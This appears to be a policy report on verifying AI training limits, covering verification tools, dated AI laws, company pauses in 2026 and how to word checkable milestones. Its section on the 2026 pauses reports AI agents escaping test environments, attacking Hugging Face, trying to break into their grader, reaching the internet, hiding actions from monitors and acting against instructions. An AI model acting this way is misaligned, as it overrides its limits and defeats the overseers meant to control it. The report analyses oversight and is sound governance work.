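Adding a secure processor beside each existing chip might be quicker than developing a new generation of chips. The processor could save snapshots of the chip's memory or control its connections, and a sealed enclosure would destroy the chip if anyone tampered with it. Scher and Thiergart estimated in November 2024 that engineers could probably design and test one version in less than two years and then fit it to existing chips. Almost two years later, according to IFP, most promising verification technologies still had no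 working prototype. The estimate is perhaps best read as the time needed once a well-funded project starts.

Experts disagree more about secure shared facilities, where inspectors would re-run samples or test models. Scher and Thiergart call mutually trusted computing infrastructure "a tall order" and want work on it to begin early. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) says data centres able to protect AI models from the most capable states can be built today with proven technologies. IFP quotes RAND's estimates that a proof of concept would cost $37–50 million and a full-scale version $277–345 million.

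The two positions are compatible because RAND's facility would protect one owner's models from outsiders, while a verification facility also has to convince two rivals that neither has tampered with it. Both rivals might need to inspect every component and watch the building permanently, and the building might perhaps have to be in a third country. Its cost would be modest compared with that of frontier data centres, so agreeing on the design and location would probably take longer than construction.

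Limits on deployment would need some of the same tools. If a rule allows companies to deploy only tested models, inspectors have to know that the model a company runs is the one that passed. Scher and Thiergart suggest testing the model in a protected part of a chip, then checking that the model in use has the same code and parameters. They expected simple versions soon, though these might not be secure enough against a state. DiFR could add spot checks of the model's answers. Both methods identify the model but don't show that the safety tests were any good. A company could also run an extra copy at a site that inspectors don't know about.

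### Where the surveys disagree

The surveys give different impressions of how soon governments could verify a limit. Scher and Thiergart consider verification of many agreements likely to be feasible "even if it is needed very soon", although most of their methods require years of research. Harack and colleagues say that rules on computing in data centres are not verifiable today but would be after five years of serious effort, or "a few years" in their abstract. Baker and colleagues give no date in their summary, but say that staff-based methods could provide some assurance with little preparation, while states could probably evade methods based on chips, taps and sensors until researchers make substantial progress.

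Much of the difference between the estimates comes from how much access each survey assumes. Scher and Thiergart assume strong political will and argue that intrusive inspections can often replace missing technology. Harack and colleagues deliberately assume difficult conditions, in which military and intelligence agencies use AI for secret work, rules may apply to that work too, and developers can train large models across many small sites. Under those conditions, inspectors cannot freely tour facilities and read the code. Governments should therefore plan with the earlier estimate if they expect to admit inspectors and the later one if they expect to refuse them.

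The surveys also recommend different combinations of verification methods. Baker and colleagues describe six layers: security features in chips, network taps, physical sensors, whistleblowers, interviews and national intelligence. They argue that any complete layer could verify compliance on its own, and that using several would protect against the failure of one. Harack and colleagues base one scheme on special verification hardware in data centres and a shared data centre for confidential checks. Scher and Thiergart would track chips, exclude sites too small to matter, and re-run computations, among other checks, to show that the remaining sites had no spare time for a forbidden run.

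No one has tried any of these combinations as a whole, and Baker and colleagues limit their analysis to thousands of chips running for several months. That scope covers a limit like the 10^26 FLOP in the example but not MIRI's limit, which 1,000 H100-equivalents could break in about 29 days at 40% of rated speed. The surveys are also not fully independent. Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, co-wrote both the RAND and Oxford Martin reports, and Aaron Scher of MIRI contributed to the latter. The surveys' broad agreement on the tools is therefore weaker evidence than agreement among three separate investigations would be.

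Most of this work also concerns chips that inspectors already know about. Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals and found that the proposals focused more on monitoring known sites than on finding hidden ones or controlling the supply of new chips. They expect the search for hidden sites to fail first as the computing limit falls. Better sensors in declared data centres would not solve that problem, however long the verification period.

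### Preparing the tools before the notice period

Governments can shorten the wait by developing the tools before they negotiate a limit. IFP says that barely 50 people worldwide work on technical AI verification, even by optimistic counts. It proposes a consortium of AI companies, charities and government, co-led by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the US government's AI testing body. The consortium would set deadlines for each technology, fund researchers and build a pilot data centre that outsiders could verify.

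It would also lend researchers equipment. One advanced server can cost hundreds of thousands of dollars, and a complete rack can cost more than $3 million. IFP thinks an ideal cluster for building prototypes might cost tens of millions, which few university groups could afford.

IFP's most useful proposal is probably a competition between teams that sign mock agreements. Each team would get a cluster using less than a megawatt, roughly 1,000 H100-equivalents at most, and run real AI work on it. The organisers would pay prizes to teams that broke an agreement without being caught and to teams that proved another had cheated. This would test detection against people trying to evade it, which the laboratory studies have barely done. If American and Chinese teams took part, it could serve some of the same purpose as the 1988 Joint Verification Experiment. A contest would still understate the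 danger from a state, which has more money, more time and its own intelligence services.

To find hidden sites, IFP's plan relies on better intelligence and a registry of chip sales. IFP also wants Washington to use the new dialogue with Beijing to discuss which verification tools each side would accept. The plan recommends tighter export controls to extend the American lead in AI, which IFP argues would give the United States more time and bargaining power. But a larger lead could also make Washington less willing to accept monitoring, for the reason Daley gives, and China may suspect that the inspections are meant to preserve its disadvantage.

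### What 30 days, six months and two years could deliver

The table below combines these estimates with the state of the technology in late 2026. It assumes that both governments cooperate, inspectors have legal access from the first day, and engineers have done no special preparation. It is a rough judgement, and the two-year row is the least certain because it depends on tools that nobody has tested at full scale. The registration dates in MIRI's draft, from Day 1 to Year 2, cover only how fast authorities would find the chips, and checking what the chips do could take longer.

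| Verification period | What inspectors could probably check | What would remain uncertain | Limits that might be workable |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 days | Declarations against sales records; first visits to the largest sites; interviews; satellite searches for undeclared sites above about 10 megawatts; whether chips are off | What running chips compute; smaller or well-hidden sites | A shutdown of the largest declared clusters, or a standstill on moving their chips |
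| Six months | Chip counts at most large declared sites; sealed cameras; slower connections between groups of chips; small trials of power sensors and re-running | Whether sensors and re-running work across a whole data centre; smaller hidden sites | A ban on very large runs, with inspectors permanently at the main sites and some sites reserved for inference |
| Two years | If development starts at once and succeeds: network taps and power sensors at the main sites, a first shared facility for re-running samples, and some secure processors fitted to existing chips | Whether the new tools withstand a determined state; secure features in most chips; small hidden sites | A high computing limit that still permits smaller training runs, with less need for inspectors to see secret work |

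## Observation: dated AI laws and announced pauses

Several governments have passed AI laws that take effect on set dates, and in 2026 two leading companies announced pauses in their own training. These cases give some direct evidence of how AI developers behave around a deadline or a stop. They are better evidence about preparation, delay and public notice than about cheating between governments, because the laws bind companies, which a regulator can fine or order to hand over documents, while a rival state can refuse both.

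### The EU's dates for general-purpose models

The EU AI Act gave developers of general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT, over a year to prepare.

| Date | What happens |
|---|---|
| 21 May 2024 | EU governments give final approval |
| 1 August 2024 | The Act enters into force |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties apply to new general-purpose models |
| 2 August 2026 | The European Commission can enforce these duties with fines |
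| 2 August 2027 | Models already on the market before 2 August 2025 must comply |

For a year, developers had duties that the Commission could not yet enforce. If an arms control treaty followed the same timetable, its limit would take effect a year before inspectors had any powers. The gap did less harm in Europe because most of the duties concern documents and tests, which a regulator can still demand a year late, whereas nobody can reverse a forbidden training run.

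The Act also contains a rule close to advance notice of a training run. The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP poses a "systemic risk". The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting this threshold, or of learning that the model will meet it. Large runs need a lot of planning, so a developer usually knows the total compute before training begins.

Even so, a training run can finish well before the two weeks are up. At 40% of rated speed, 100,000 H100-equivalents reach 10^25 FLOP in about 2.9 days. A developer that settled the size of such a run the day before it started could lawfully notify the Commission ten days after it finished. The developer also doesn't have to wait for a reply before training. Under this rule, a regulator can learn which large models exist or are coming, but it doesn't get time to stop one.

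### Why the high-risk rules came late

The Act's strictest rules for companies that use AI cover "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants or decides who gets a loan. These rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026, two years after the Act entered into force. On 27 July, six days before that date, an amending law called the Digital Omnibus took effect and postponed them to 2 December 2027. It also delayed the rules for AI built into regulated products, such as lifts, from August 2027 to August 2028.

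One explanation is that long notice makes delay more likely, in this case by giving opponents two years to organise and wait for the politics to change. In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European companies asked for a two-year pause. The European Commission refused, but in November it proposed a postponement itself.

The other explanation is that nobody had finished the technical standards telling companies how to comply. European standards bodies were supposed to deliver them in 2025. The Commission also missed its February 2026 deadline for guidance on which systems count as high-risk.

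Companies also lobbied against the rules for general-purpose models, and the code of practice that explains those rules was about two months late. But the code appeared on 10 July 2025, three weeks before the rules applied, and the rules took effect on schedule. This suggests that missing standards did more to delay the high-risk rules than the length of the notice did. The comparison is imperfect because the high-risk rules affect thousands of ordinary businesses and so had far more opponents.

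The two explanations also overlap. Industry experts help write European standards, so companies that dislike a rule may have little reason to finish the standards quickly. American officials who opposed a test ban similarly benefited from long arguments about measuring instruments. If an AI limit can begin only when its monitoring is ready, negotiators should be careful about who decides whether it is ready.

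The Commission initially wanted to link the new start date to its finding that the standards were available, with a latest possible date in case they never were. Parliament and the national governments chose fixed dates instead, which are easier to plan for. However, companies had no certainty until the final week. Those that had spent money to be ready by August gained little from it, and they may well prepare later next time. In the theory of deadline rushes, postponement lowers the probability that companies assign to a rule taking effect, which reduces their reason to prepare as well as their reason to rush.

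### Shorter notice in American states

California gave developers only about three months to prepare for SB 53, the state's law on frontier AI. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, and it applied from 1 January 2026. It requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents. Most of them already had such frameworks, so the new work was modest.

New York gave developers about a year to prepare for the RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025 and which takes effect on 1 January 2027. Developers will have to report serious safety incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California, so they need staff who can recognise and assess an incident quickly. Illinois' SB 315 requires audits only from 2028, which gives more organisations time to learn how to audit a frontier developer, as few know how to do so now.

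These periods fit the idea that notice should last as long as the slowest preparation takes, although political bargaining probably also influenced them. They provide little evidence of how much notice a training limit would need, because neither California nor New York restricts the size of a training run, and neither state has to find hidden data centres before its law can work.

### Whether companies rushed or prepared

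The EU's rule for existing models gave developers a reason to release models before 2 August 2025. Models released before that date had two more years to comply, while later ones had to comply at once. Yet Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.1 on 5 August, and OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August. OpenAI could have postponed its EU duties for GPT-5 until 2027 by releasing it a week earlier.

Other companies released models in July, but important releases come out in most months, so those dates are little evidence of a rush. The two August launches are better evidence because they show that developers passed up an easy exemption. They probably had little to gain from it, since they already did much of the required testing, could not be fined for another year, and would have had to comply with their next model anyway. A ban on larger training runs would hurt them far more, so the absence of a rush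 in 2025 is weak evidence that they would not rush before such a ban.

The evidence of early preparation is clearer. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft had all signed the EU code of practice by the time the duties applied, although Meta refused. In December 2025, shortly before California's law took effect, Anthropic published a compliance framework for it. The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, notes that Anthropic kept this framework separate from its own safety policy. He takes this as a sign that the document a company writes for the law may not be the one it follows. An inspector who checked only whether the company had filed its framework on time would not detect this.

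### A promise that the company could change

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy had long contained the best-known promise to pause, which applied to development of more capable models if the company's safeguards were inadequate. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, removed that commitment. Under it, Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors.

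Under Anthropic's old promise, the company could have had to stop alone, which critics of unilateral pauses often say may hand the lead to a less careful rival. The new version addresses this by making the pause depend on how Anthropic compares with its competitors. This makes it harder for outsiders to check, because they would have to judge both the safeguards and the size of Anthropic's lead over models that other companies keep secret.

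Anthropic could also change the policy on its own. Treaties normally require notice of withdrawal, but a company's voluntary policy requires notice only if the company includes that requirement. Rivals or governments that had planned around the pledge could not have held Anthropic to the old wording.

Despite the change, Anthropic announced two pauses or delays later that year, so evidently neither required a formal pledge.

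### Four pauses in 2026

The first pauses followed an incident in July. Holland & Knight, an American law firm, reports that about 1,200 OpenAI agents escaped from the closed environment where OpenAI was testing their hacking skills. Hundreds of them attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, and some tried to break into the system that was grading them.

Much of the work the companies then stopped was reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and the training strengthens whatever behaviour scores well. Models often have access to software tools and computer networks during this training, so they can cause trouble before release.

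| Pause | When the public learned of it | What stopped | Condition for restarting | End |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, August | 18 August, after it began | Some reinforcement learning for two weeks; also its largest planned run | Stronger safeguards, judged by OpenAI | Largest run restarted on 28 August |
| Anthropic, August | 31 August, after it began | Outside tests of hacking skills and riskier reinforcement learning | Anthropic's own decision | Several weeks; exact date unclear |
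| OpenAI, September | By 25 September, about five days after it began | Other training, testing and tool use with its most capable models | OpenAI's confidence in new safeguards | 1 October, disclosed on 23 October |
| Anthropic, November | 30 November, in the month training was due to start | Main training of its next frontier model | Enough progress on safety and security, judged by Anthropic | Planned for January 2027 |

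OpenAI's August announcement covered less than some headlines suggested. Heath (2026), in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, reported that the company had paused frontier training efforts and moved resources to safety. The two-week halt applied to reinforcement learning for models OpenAI was preparing to deploy, while the largest planned run stayed on hold for longer. Readers who saw only that OpenAI had "paused training" could not tell which computations were still running.

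Anthropic's August pause was similar. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic's model Mythos 5 had continued to believe it was in a simulation while it took real actions against instructions. Anthropic asked METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, to review the incidents. Such a review can establish what went wrong, but it doesn't by itself confirm that the risky training stopped or when it resumed.

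The best-documented pause began in September, after one of OpenAI's research models used a configuration error to gain limited access to the internet. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes the company's statement that training resumed on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that OpenAI did not tell the public until 23 October, 22 days after training restarted.

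*Securing our frontier model training environment* gives a fairly detailed account of what OpenAI did before restarting. It says the company built offline training environments and used its own strongest models to attack them. The agents escaped from hardened virtual machines, found new routes to the internet and communicated between supposedly isolated tasks. OpenAI repaired these weaknesses and said it had found no route to the internet that agents could easily use while hiding from its monitors.

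Most of this evidence comes from OpenAI itself. On 22 October, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety group, reported that they had found several more weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems. One could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. The Straits Times reported that OpenAI said it had patched all the weaknesses that affected safeguards on its live systems, but that the reviewers had not verified the repairs. The findings came from a pilot review earlier in the year, which did not check the September pause either.

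Remote monitoring would hardly have helped confirm the pause, because the company could have used the same chips for other work. Confirming such a pause requires seeing the records of what the chips were doing.

None of the August or September pauses caused a deadline rush, since nobody outside knew about them in advance. Pausing without notice is sensible in an emergency, when even a day's notice would leave a dangerous system running, but the same reasoning doesn't apply to restarting. OpenAI could have announced on 30 September that training would resume the next day. That would have given nobody a reason to hurry, and outsiders could then have asked what had changed.

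### Anthropic's delay to January

Anthropic's most recent delay is closer to a planned limit. In November it postponed the main training of its next frontier model by at least six weeks, to January. Mathur, in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, reports that no safety or security incident prompted the decision. The company had raised the standards it wanted to meet before training. It moved more than 100 additional employees to safety and security projects and said it had already fixed over 18,000 security issues in its internal systems.

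Sambad English's *Anthropic postpones next AI model release to focus on safety work* reports that smaller research projects continued and that Anthropic would extend the delay in training if it was dissatisfied with its progress by January. Anthropic also postponed the general release of some advanced models. Unlike the earlier pauses, this one gave outsiders a specific month to watch for. But Anthropic alone decides whether progress is satisfactory, and an outsider would need to see its earlier plans to confirm that training would otherwise have begun in November.

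The effect of the pauses on the pace of development is uncertain. If task horizons double every four months, as assumed earlier, they grow by about 27% in six weeks and about 6% in 11 days. Those figures are upper bounds on the growth a pause could prevent, because researchers kept working on other projects. Mathur notes that leading American companies are often only a few months apart, so a six-week pause could still be a real commercial sacrifice.

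### What "Pacing the Frontier" asked for

More than 1,200 employees of the leading AI companies had already asked for something broader than pauses at single firms. Their short public statement, "Pacing the Frontier", appeared in summer 2026 and asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and political tools for controlling the pace of automated AI research. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* stresses that the statement asked for the ability to slow down together if necessary and did not call for a stop.

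The signatories included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. In published comments, signatories disagreed about what should follow. OpenAI researcher Joshua Achiam said he did not know what form the tools should take and hoped they would not become excessive. John Schulman of the AI company Thinking Machines wanted laboratories to design voluntary mechanisms before the government stepped in. Danny Sawyer of Google thought deliberate pacing might do more harm than good, but preferred a plan to a panicked reaction in a crisis.

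Fortune reported that some people in the industry saw the August pauses as a direct result of the statement. The timing fits, and managers may find it easier to pause when their own staff have asked for restraint. But agents at both companies had just attacked real systems. Those incidents are enough to explain the pauses, so the pauses are poor evidence that the statement can produce a slowdown without an incident.

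### Amodei's proposal for embedded evaluators

On 12 September, Amodei (2026) proposed in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that every frontier company give outside evaluators ongoing access similar to that of employees. Companies in democratic countries would then coordinate, with help from their governments, on safety standards and limits on the speed of progress. Finally, those governments would try to reach an understanding with authoritarian states. Anthropic immediately committed to giving evaluators this access.

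The Anthropic co-founder compared permanent evaluators to bank supervisors, who sometimes work inside the banks they oversee. The evaluators would check whether a company followed its stated practices, report incidents, and study both its training process and its finished models. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* quotes his argument that voluntary standards would work better if such evaluators could verify them. They are the part of the plan most relevant to announced pauses, because someone inside the company could see whether a training run had really stopped.

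There is a good technical case for external testing during development. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. A model can do harm inside a company long before its release, and much of the risk depends on the company's monitoring and procedures. Apollo's business is testing models, and it was preparing to become an embedded evaluator, so it has an interest in the conclusion. But its point about timing holds, because a test before release comes too late to prevent an escape during training.

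OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company would adopt the idea too. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that Elon Musk supported the call in general but expected companies to hold back new abilities from the public while research continued. If most of the danger arises during development, holding back releases would do little to reduce it.

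Governments were less welcoming. Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, reports that Trump rejected a slowdown and that the Chinese newspaper Global Times described the proposal as an attempt to preserve American dominance. The newspaper's complaint has some basis in the text, since Amodei wants coordination with China but also continued restrictions on selling it advanced chips.

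Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees that commercial competition makes the risks worse, but objects to letting the industry supervise itself. He points out that Anthropic was ahead of its competitors and preparing to sell shares to the public when Amodei made his appeal. A slowdown, like a standstill between states, would suit whoever was ahead. This is a good reason for someone else to set the terms, though it doesn't show that Amodei was insincere.

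### What the evaluators can see

A month later, on 15 October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had started to give a METR team employee-like access and that METR would publish its findings. By then Anthropic had signed the White House Accord, in which several technology firms promised to use outside auditors or evaluators.

CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that six METR employees have Anthropic computers, office space and roughly the same internal access as the company's own risk assessors. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged documents or the architecture of the models. Anthropic cannot veto their findings on risks, incidents and its practices, but it can remove narrowly defined information before publication. METR may publicly disagree with a removal, without revealing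 what Anthropic took out.

Only METR has employee-like access so far, and other evaluators have weaker rights. SecureBio, which studies biological risks, is reviewing one chapter of Anthropic's August risk report and needs approval before it publishes. Anthropic is still developing a middle level of access that would let evaluators publish without approval.

These terms came out of a disagreement over what reviewers could publish. Earlier that week, Reuters had reported that both Anthropic and OpenAI wanted significant control over this because they feared losing trade secrets. Anthropic reportedly became more flexible during the talks. Coe and Vaynman describe a larger version of this problem between states, where access that reassures one side also exposes the other. If a company finds it hard to trust a friendly non-profit it chose itself, a government will find it much harder to trust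 a rival's inspectors.

The team's small size is another weakness. "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab," the security specialist Jacob Krell said in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*. He expected them to spend most of their time keeping up with internal documents and to leave much unreviewed. Six people could probably handle a narrower task, such as confirming that one large training run had stopped, especially if they could read the schedule for the computing clusters. They would struggle to show that nobody was continuing the same work under another name.

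The blogger thezvi thinks the companies have not delivered everything "employee-like access" promised, because providing it while protecting their intellectual property proved expensive and inconvenient. The exclusion of model architecture from that access supports this view. The exclusion might not prevent evaluators from confirming a pause, but it could prevent them from judging whether a new method was risky enough to justify one.

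In a separate project with deeper access, METR's researchers studied internal Anthropic data and interviewed staff from mid-August to late October. They concluded that the company's models were improving about twice as fast as a year earlier on well-specified tasks, with a plausible range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times. They thought AI's own help with the research probably caused most of the acceleration. The period included Anthropic's August pause and Amodei's appeal to slow down, so neither had prevented rapid progress over the year as a whole.

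Chan and Huamani list several of METR's own doubts in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid CEO's call to slowdown*. The gain might apply only to tasks that software can grade, and Anthropic might have understated its earlier progress. METR's researchers also disagreed among themselves, and Anthropic's redactions kept them from publishing more detailed estimates.

Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the redactions made the work harder to check. In a post quoted by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argued that publishing the causes of the speed-up would help other developers go faster too. That is a reasonable concern, but the redactions mean the public has to trust METR's conclusions without seeing the basis for them.

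The report also led to a dispute over whether Anthropic had already crossed the threshold for "dramatic acceleration" of AI research in its current safety policy. Ajeya Cotra of METR thought the findings suggested that it had (quoted in thezvi, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*). McCandlish said that Anthropic would publish its own analysis of where it stood. Under a voluntary policy, an evaluator can provide the measurement, but the company still decides whether it triggers a duty.

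### Why companies cannot simply agree to pause

A joint pause would remove a company's fear that its caution only helps its rivals, but American competition law is an obstacle. The Sherman Act forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Holland & Knight explains that a court could treat a promise among laboratories to slow development as an agreement to limit output, like one among competing factories to produce less.

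Courts treat such an agreement as illegal, regardless of its motives or effects, if its only purpose is to restrict output. If the restriction is part of a legitimate joint project, judges weigh the benefits for competition against the harm. Holland & Knight thinks a safety argument is unlikely to save a pause that a court judges under the stricter rule.

A 1990 Supreme Court case shows how firm that rule can be. Lawyers in Washington who defended poor clients had jointly refused new cases until their fees rose. They argued that better pay would improve their clients' defence, but the Court ruled against them. Courts might also rule against AI companies that jointly stopped training to protect the public.

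The risk therefore depends heavily on how an arrangement is worded and structured. Companies run less risk if they fund safety research together but each set their own timetable. A law that protects some joint research offers partial protection, but Holland & Knight does not consider it enough for a pacing agreement. Embedded evaluators avoid the problem because each company can admit them without making an agreement with its competitors.

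Competition law may also affect how companies announce pauses. A firm can pause on its own and tell the public afterwards, as OpenAI and Anthropic did in August. If it announced that it would pause on a certain date provided its rivals did too, lawyers might worry that this looked like an invitation to make an illegal agreement. The legally safest pause therefore gives competitors little chance to prepare a matching one.

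Governments can remove the obstacle by setting the limit themselves or exempting safety agreements from the law. Companies may lawfully ask for this together, as their employees did in "Pacing the Frontier". An international agreement would work the same way, with each government imposing the limit on its own companies.

### A waiting period instead of a pause

By the end of November, Amodei was asking for legislation. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposed compulsory risk assessments, independent tests, embedded evaluators and limits on the speed of progress. Under this proposal, regulators could block a model's training or internal use as well as its release. The paper called a full pause "infeasible and undesirable".

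Amodei's most specific proposed time limit concerns models that help build their successors. He wants the law to require developers to wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model for this purpose, so that researchers can examine it first. In the meantime, Anthropic will experiment with a 14-day wait.

Under a rule of this kind, each new model would begin its own waiting period, so the industry would not need a single start date that could cause one large rush. But a developer could save time by using a nearly finished copy for research before training officially ended, or by describing early research use as testing. To prevent that, the law would have to start the waiting period at the first copy above a certain level of ability, and evaluators would need access to records of what each copy was doing.

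Some lawmakers want to go much further. Representative Greg Casar answered Amodei by promoting a bill he and Senator Bernie Sanders have proposed, which would permanently ban superintelligent AI (Common Dreams, *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*). If laboratories expected a permanent ban, they would have a much stronger reason to finish large models early than the EU's documentation rules gave them.

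## How to word a milestone so that outsiders can check it

A milestone is an announced event, date or measured condition at which a rule starts, changes or ends. It is useful to outsiders only if its wording makes clear what would count as missing it. The best-known AI commitment of 2026 has few milestones worded this clearly.

On 29 September President Trump and leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page list of voluntary commitments. Republic World's *'Morally Binding' But Voluntary* quotes the accord's four layers of "controls and audits". Each company should monitor its models for dangerous abilities, have an internal team check the monitoring, work with an independent auditor or evaluator, and appoint an independent board committee to make sure problems get fixed.

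*Trump's AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward*, an article in Homeland Security News Wire by a former official of the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), judges the Accord by that committee's standard. CFIUS reviews foreign investments for national security risks, and by law its agreements with companies must be effective, verifiable, and monitorable and enforceable. The Accord says the companies "believe" that each of them "should" implement the four layers. The former official writes that a government lawyer would strike out both words at once, because nothing a company did could prove such a sentence false. The Accord uses "will" only where the companies promise to meet regularly to set standards.

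This slightly understates the commitment, because the signatories also say near the end that "each of our companies are committed to doing this". But they give no date, so a company that still had no outside auditor in 2030 could say it remained committed.

Even with a strong verb, a milestone is hard to check if it doesn't name an observable result. In the White House's *Promoting Advanced AI Innovation and Security*, the executive order of June 2026, Trump gave a named committee 30 days in which it "shall prioritize" the cyber defence of national security systems. The order identifies who must act and by when, but nobody could tell after the deadline whether the committee had complied. Another order, signed on the same day as the Accord, is easier to check. It gave the government 60 days to propose a federal definition of super intelligence, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*.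 Outsiders could check whether a proposal existed by the 28 November deadline without having to judge its quality.

### What the text has to settle

A checkable milestone needs eight elements, most of which the Accord lacks.

| Element | Question it answers | What the Accord provides |
|---|---|---|
| Who has the duty | Does it cover subsidiaries and partners? | Six signatory companies |
| Quantity measured | What does an inspector count? | "Robust internal controls", with no measure |
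| Counting rule | What goes into the total? | None |
| Date or condition | When could someone first break the rule? | No date for the controls or audits |
| Evidence | What must the company produce? | Reports to its own board committee |
| Examiner | Who may see the evidence? | An outside auditor or evaluator, with no common one for all companies |
| Tolerated error | How large a discrepancy is acceptable? | None |
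| Consequence | What follows a failure? | The company fixes the problem; no penalty |

Some of these gaps would be easy to fill. Outsiders can confirm that an auditor or a board committee exists, so a date and a duty to publish the names would make two of the four layers partly checkable. The gaps left by terms such as "alignment" and "robust internal controls" are harder to fill. AI governance specialist Luiza Jarovsky notes in Nautilus' *"Morally Binding" AI Safety Pledge Mocked* that the Accord neither defines these terms nor proposes a way to measure them.

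Agreeing on a definition can take years. Congress passed a law on reporting cyber incidents at critical infrastructure in 2022, and four years later a reportable incident still had no settled definition, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026). GCSP's *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI's Deadliest Risks* suggests listing types of AI incident instead, such as theft of model parameters and autonomous cyberattacks that cause harm, and allowing about 72 hours to report them.

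Drafters would then have to say when the 72 hours begin. Hugging Face detected the July attack by OpenAI's agents five days before OpenAI connected the attack to its own testing, according to Tech Policy Press' *AI Systems Are Getting More Powerful*. If the 72 hours had begun when Hugging Face detected the attack, they would have ended two days before OpenAI knew it had anything to report. But companies that investigate slowly would get more time if the period began only when they recognised their part in an incident. A rule could use the later starting point but require companies to keep the logs that show when staff first had the relevant information.

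The definition of who has the duty also matters, because a company could otherwise avoid it by moving a training run to a subsidiary. *The Great American AI Act Discussion Draft*, from the Office of Rep. Trahan, defines an "affiliate" to include companies that control each other, or share an owner, through an intermediary. That would cover a shell company, but not two independent firms that each did part of one model's training. Daley, in War on the Rocks, treats such splitting as a problem of accounting and attribution, which better detection of hidden clusters would not solve.

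Companies should not be the only source of evidence about themselves. *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025), a brief from the United Nations' scientific advisers, accepts self-reporting, but not as a substitute for outside checks. Outside checks also vary in depth. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) proposes standard "AI Assurance Levels" that describe what each kind of audit can and cannot establish. If a milestone named the required level, readers would know how much an auditor's approval meant.

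A wider margin for measurement error means fewer false accusations but more missed breaches. Suppose a rule forbids runs above 10^26 FLOP, and inspectors' estimates have a standard error of 10%. If they report a breach whenever their estimate exceeds 10^26, they will wrongly accuse the operator of a lawful 9.5 × 10^25 run about 30% of the time. If they wait for an estimate of 1.2 × 10^26, that risk falls below 1%, but they will miss a forbidden run of 1.1 × 10^26 about 82% of the time. They would still catch a run of 1.5 × 10^26 about 98% of the time. Governments should therefore set the legal threshold somewhat below the size that worries them.

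The text must also state in advance what happens if a party misses the milestone, since the parties will disagree about this most after an accusation. Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) notes that the Accord has no formal enforcement mechanism. It also describes a Federal Trade Commission investigation of AI companies for possible unfair or deceptive practices. Such a regulator could probably act more easily on a broken promise if the promise was specific.

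### Rewriting a vague pledge

The pledge below and all its later versions are invented. In December 2026 an AI company announces:

> We will slow frontier training next year.

Nobody outside can check this, because nobody outside knows how fast the company would otherwise have trained. It could claim success after running fewer projects, starting one a month late, or making one smaller than an earlier plan. The company could improve the wording in six steps:

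1. It replaces the aim with an action that leaves a record: "We will declare large training runs in advance next year."
2. It gives a quantity. "Large" becomes "above 10^26 FLOP".
3. It adds a counting rule, so that it cannot split one run into several smaller ones. The total covers the whole training history of the model.
4. It sets dates. Declarations are due 60 days before a run begins. That creates a problem in January, because 60 days' notice of a run starting on 10 January would have been due on 11 November. The company therefore lists all its early runs on 1 January.
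5. It names the evidence and the people who may examine it.
6. It states the tolerated error and what happens after a breach.

The result is longer and much less quotable:

> 1. This commitment covers the company and every entity it controls, directly or through an intermediary. It applies to all training in 2027.
> 2. The company will declare to the regulator every run whose total it expects to exceed 10^26 FLOP. It will declare runs that are under way or due to begin before 2 March by 1 January, and all others at least 60 days before they begin.
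> 3. The total includes all operations, at any numerical precision, used to train the model and any earlier model it builds on. Operations used to generate attempts during reinforcement learning count towards it.
> 4. A declaration will give the planned size, sites, number of chips and dates. Within 14 days of the end of a run, the company will report the actual figures and hand over the clusters' job records.
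> 5. An evaluator whom the regulator appoints may read the job records of all the company's clusters, question staff, and publish findings without the company's approval.
> 6. An undeclared run breaks this commitment if the evaluator's estimate exceeds 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP. If the estimate is between 10^26 and 1.2 × 10^26, the company will explain it within five days.
> 7. If an undeclared run reaches 10^26 FLOP, the company will stop it, declare it, and wait 60 days before continuing. The evaluator may publish any breach at once.

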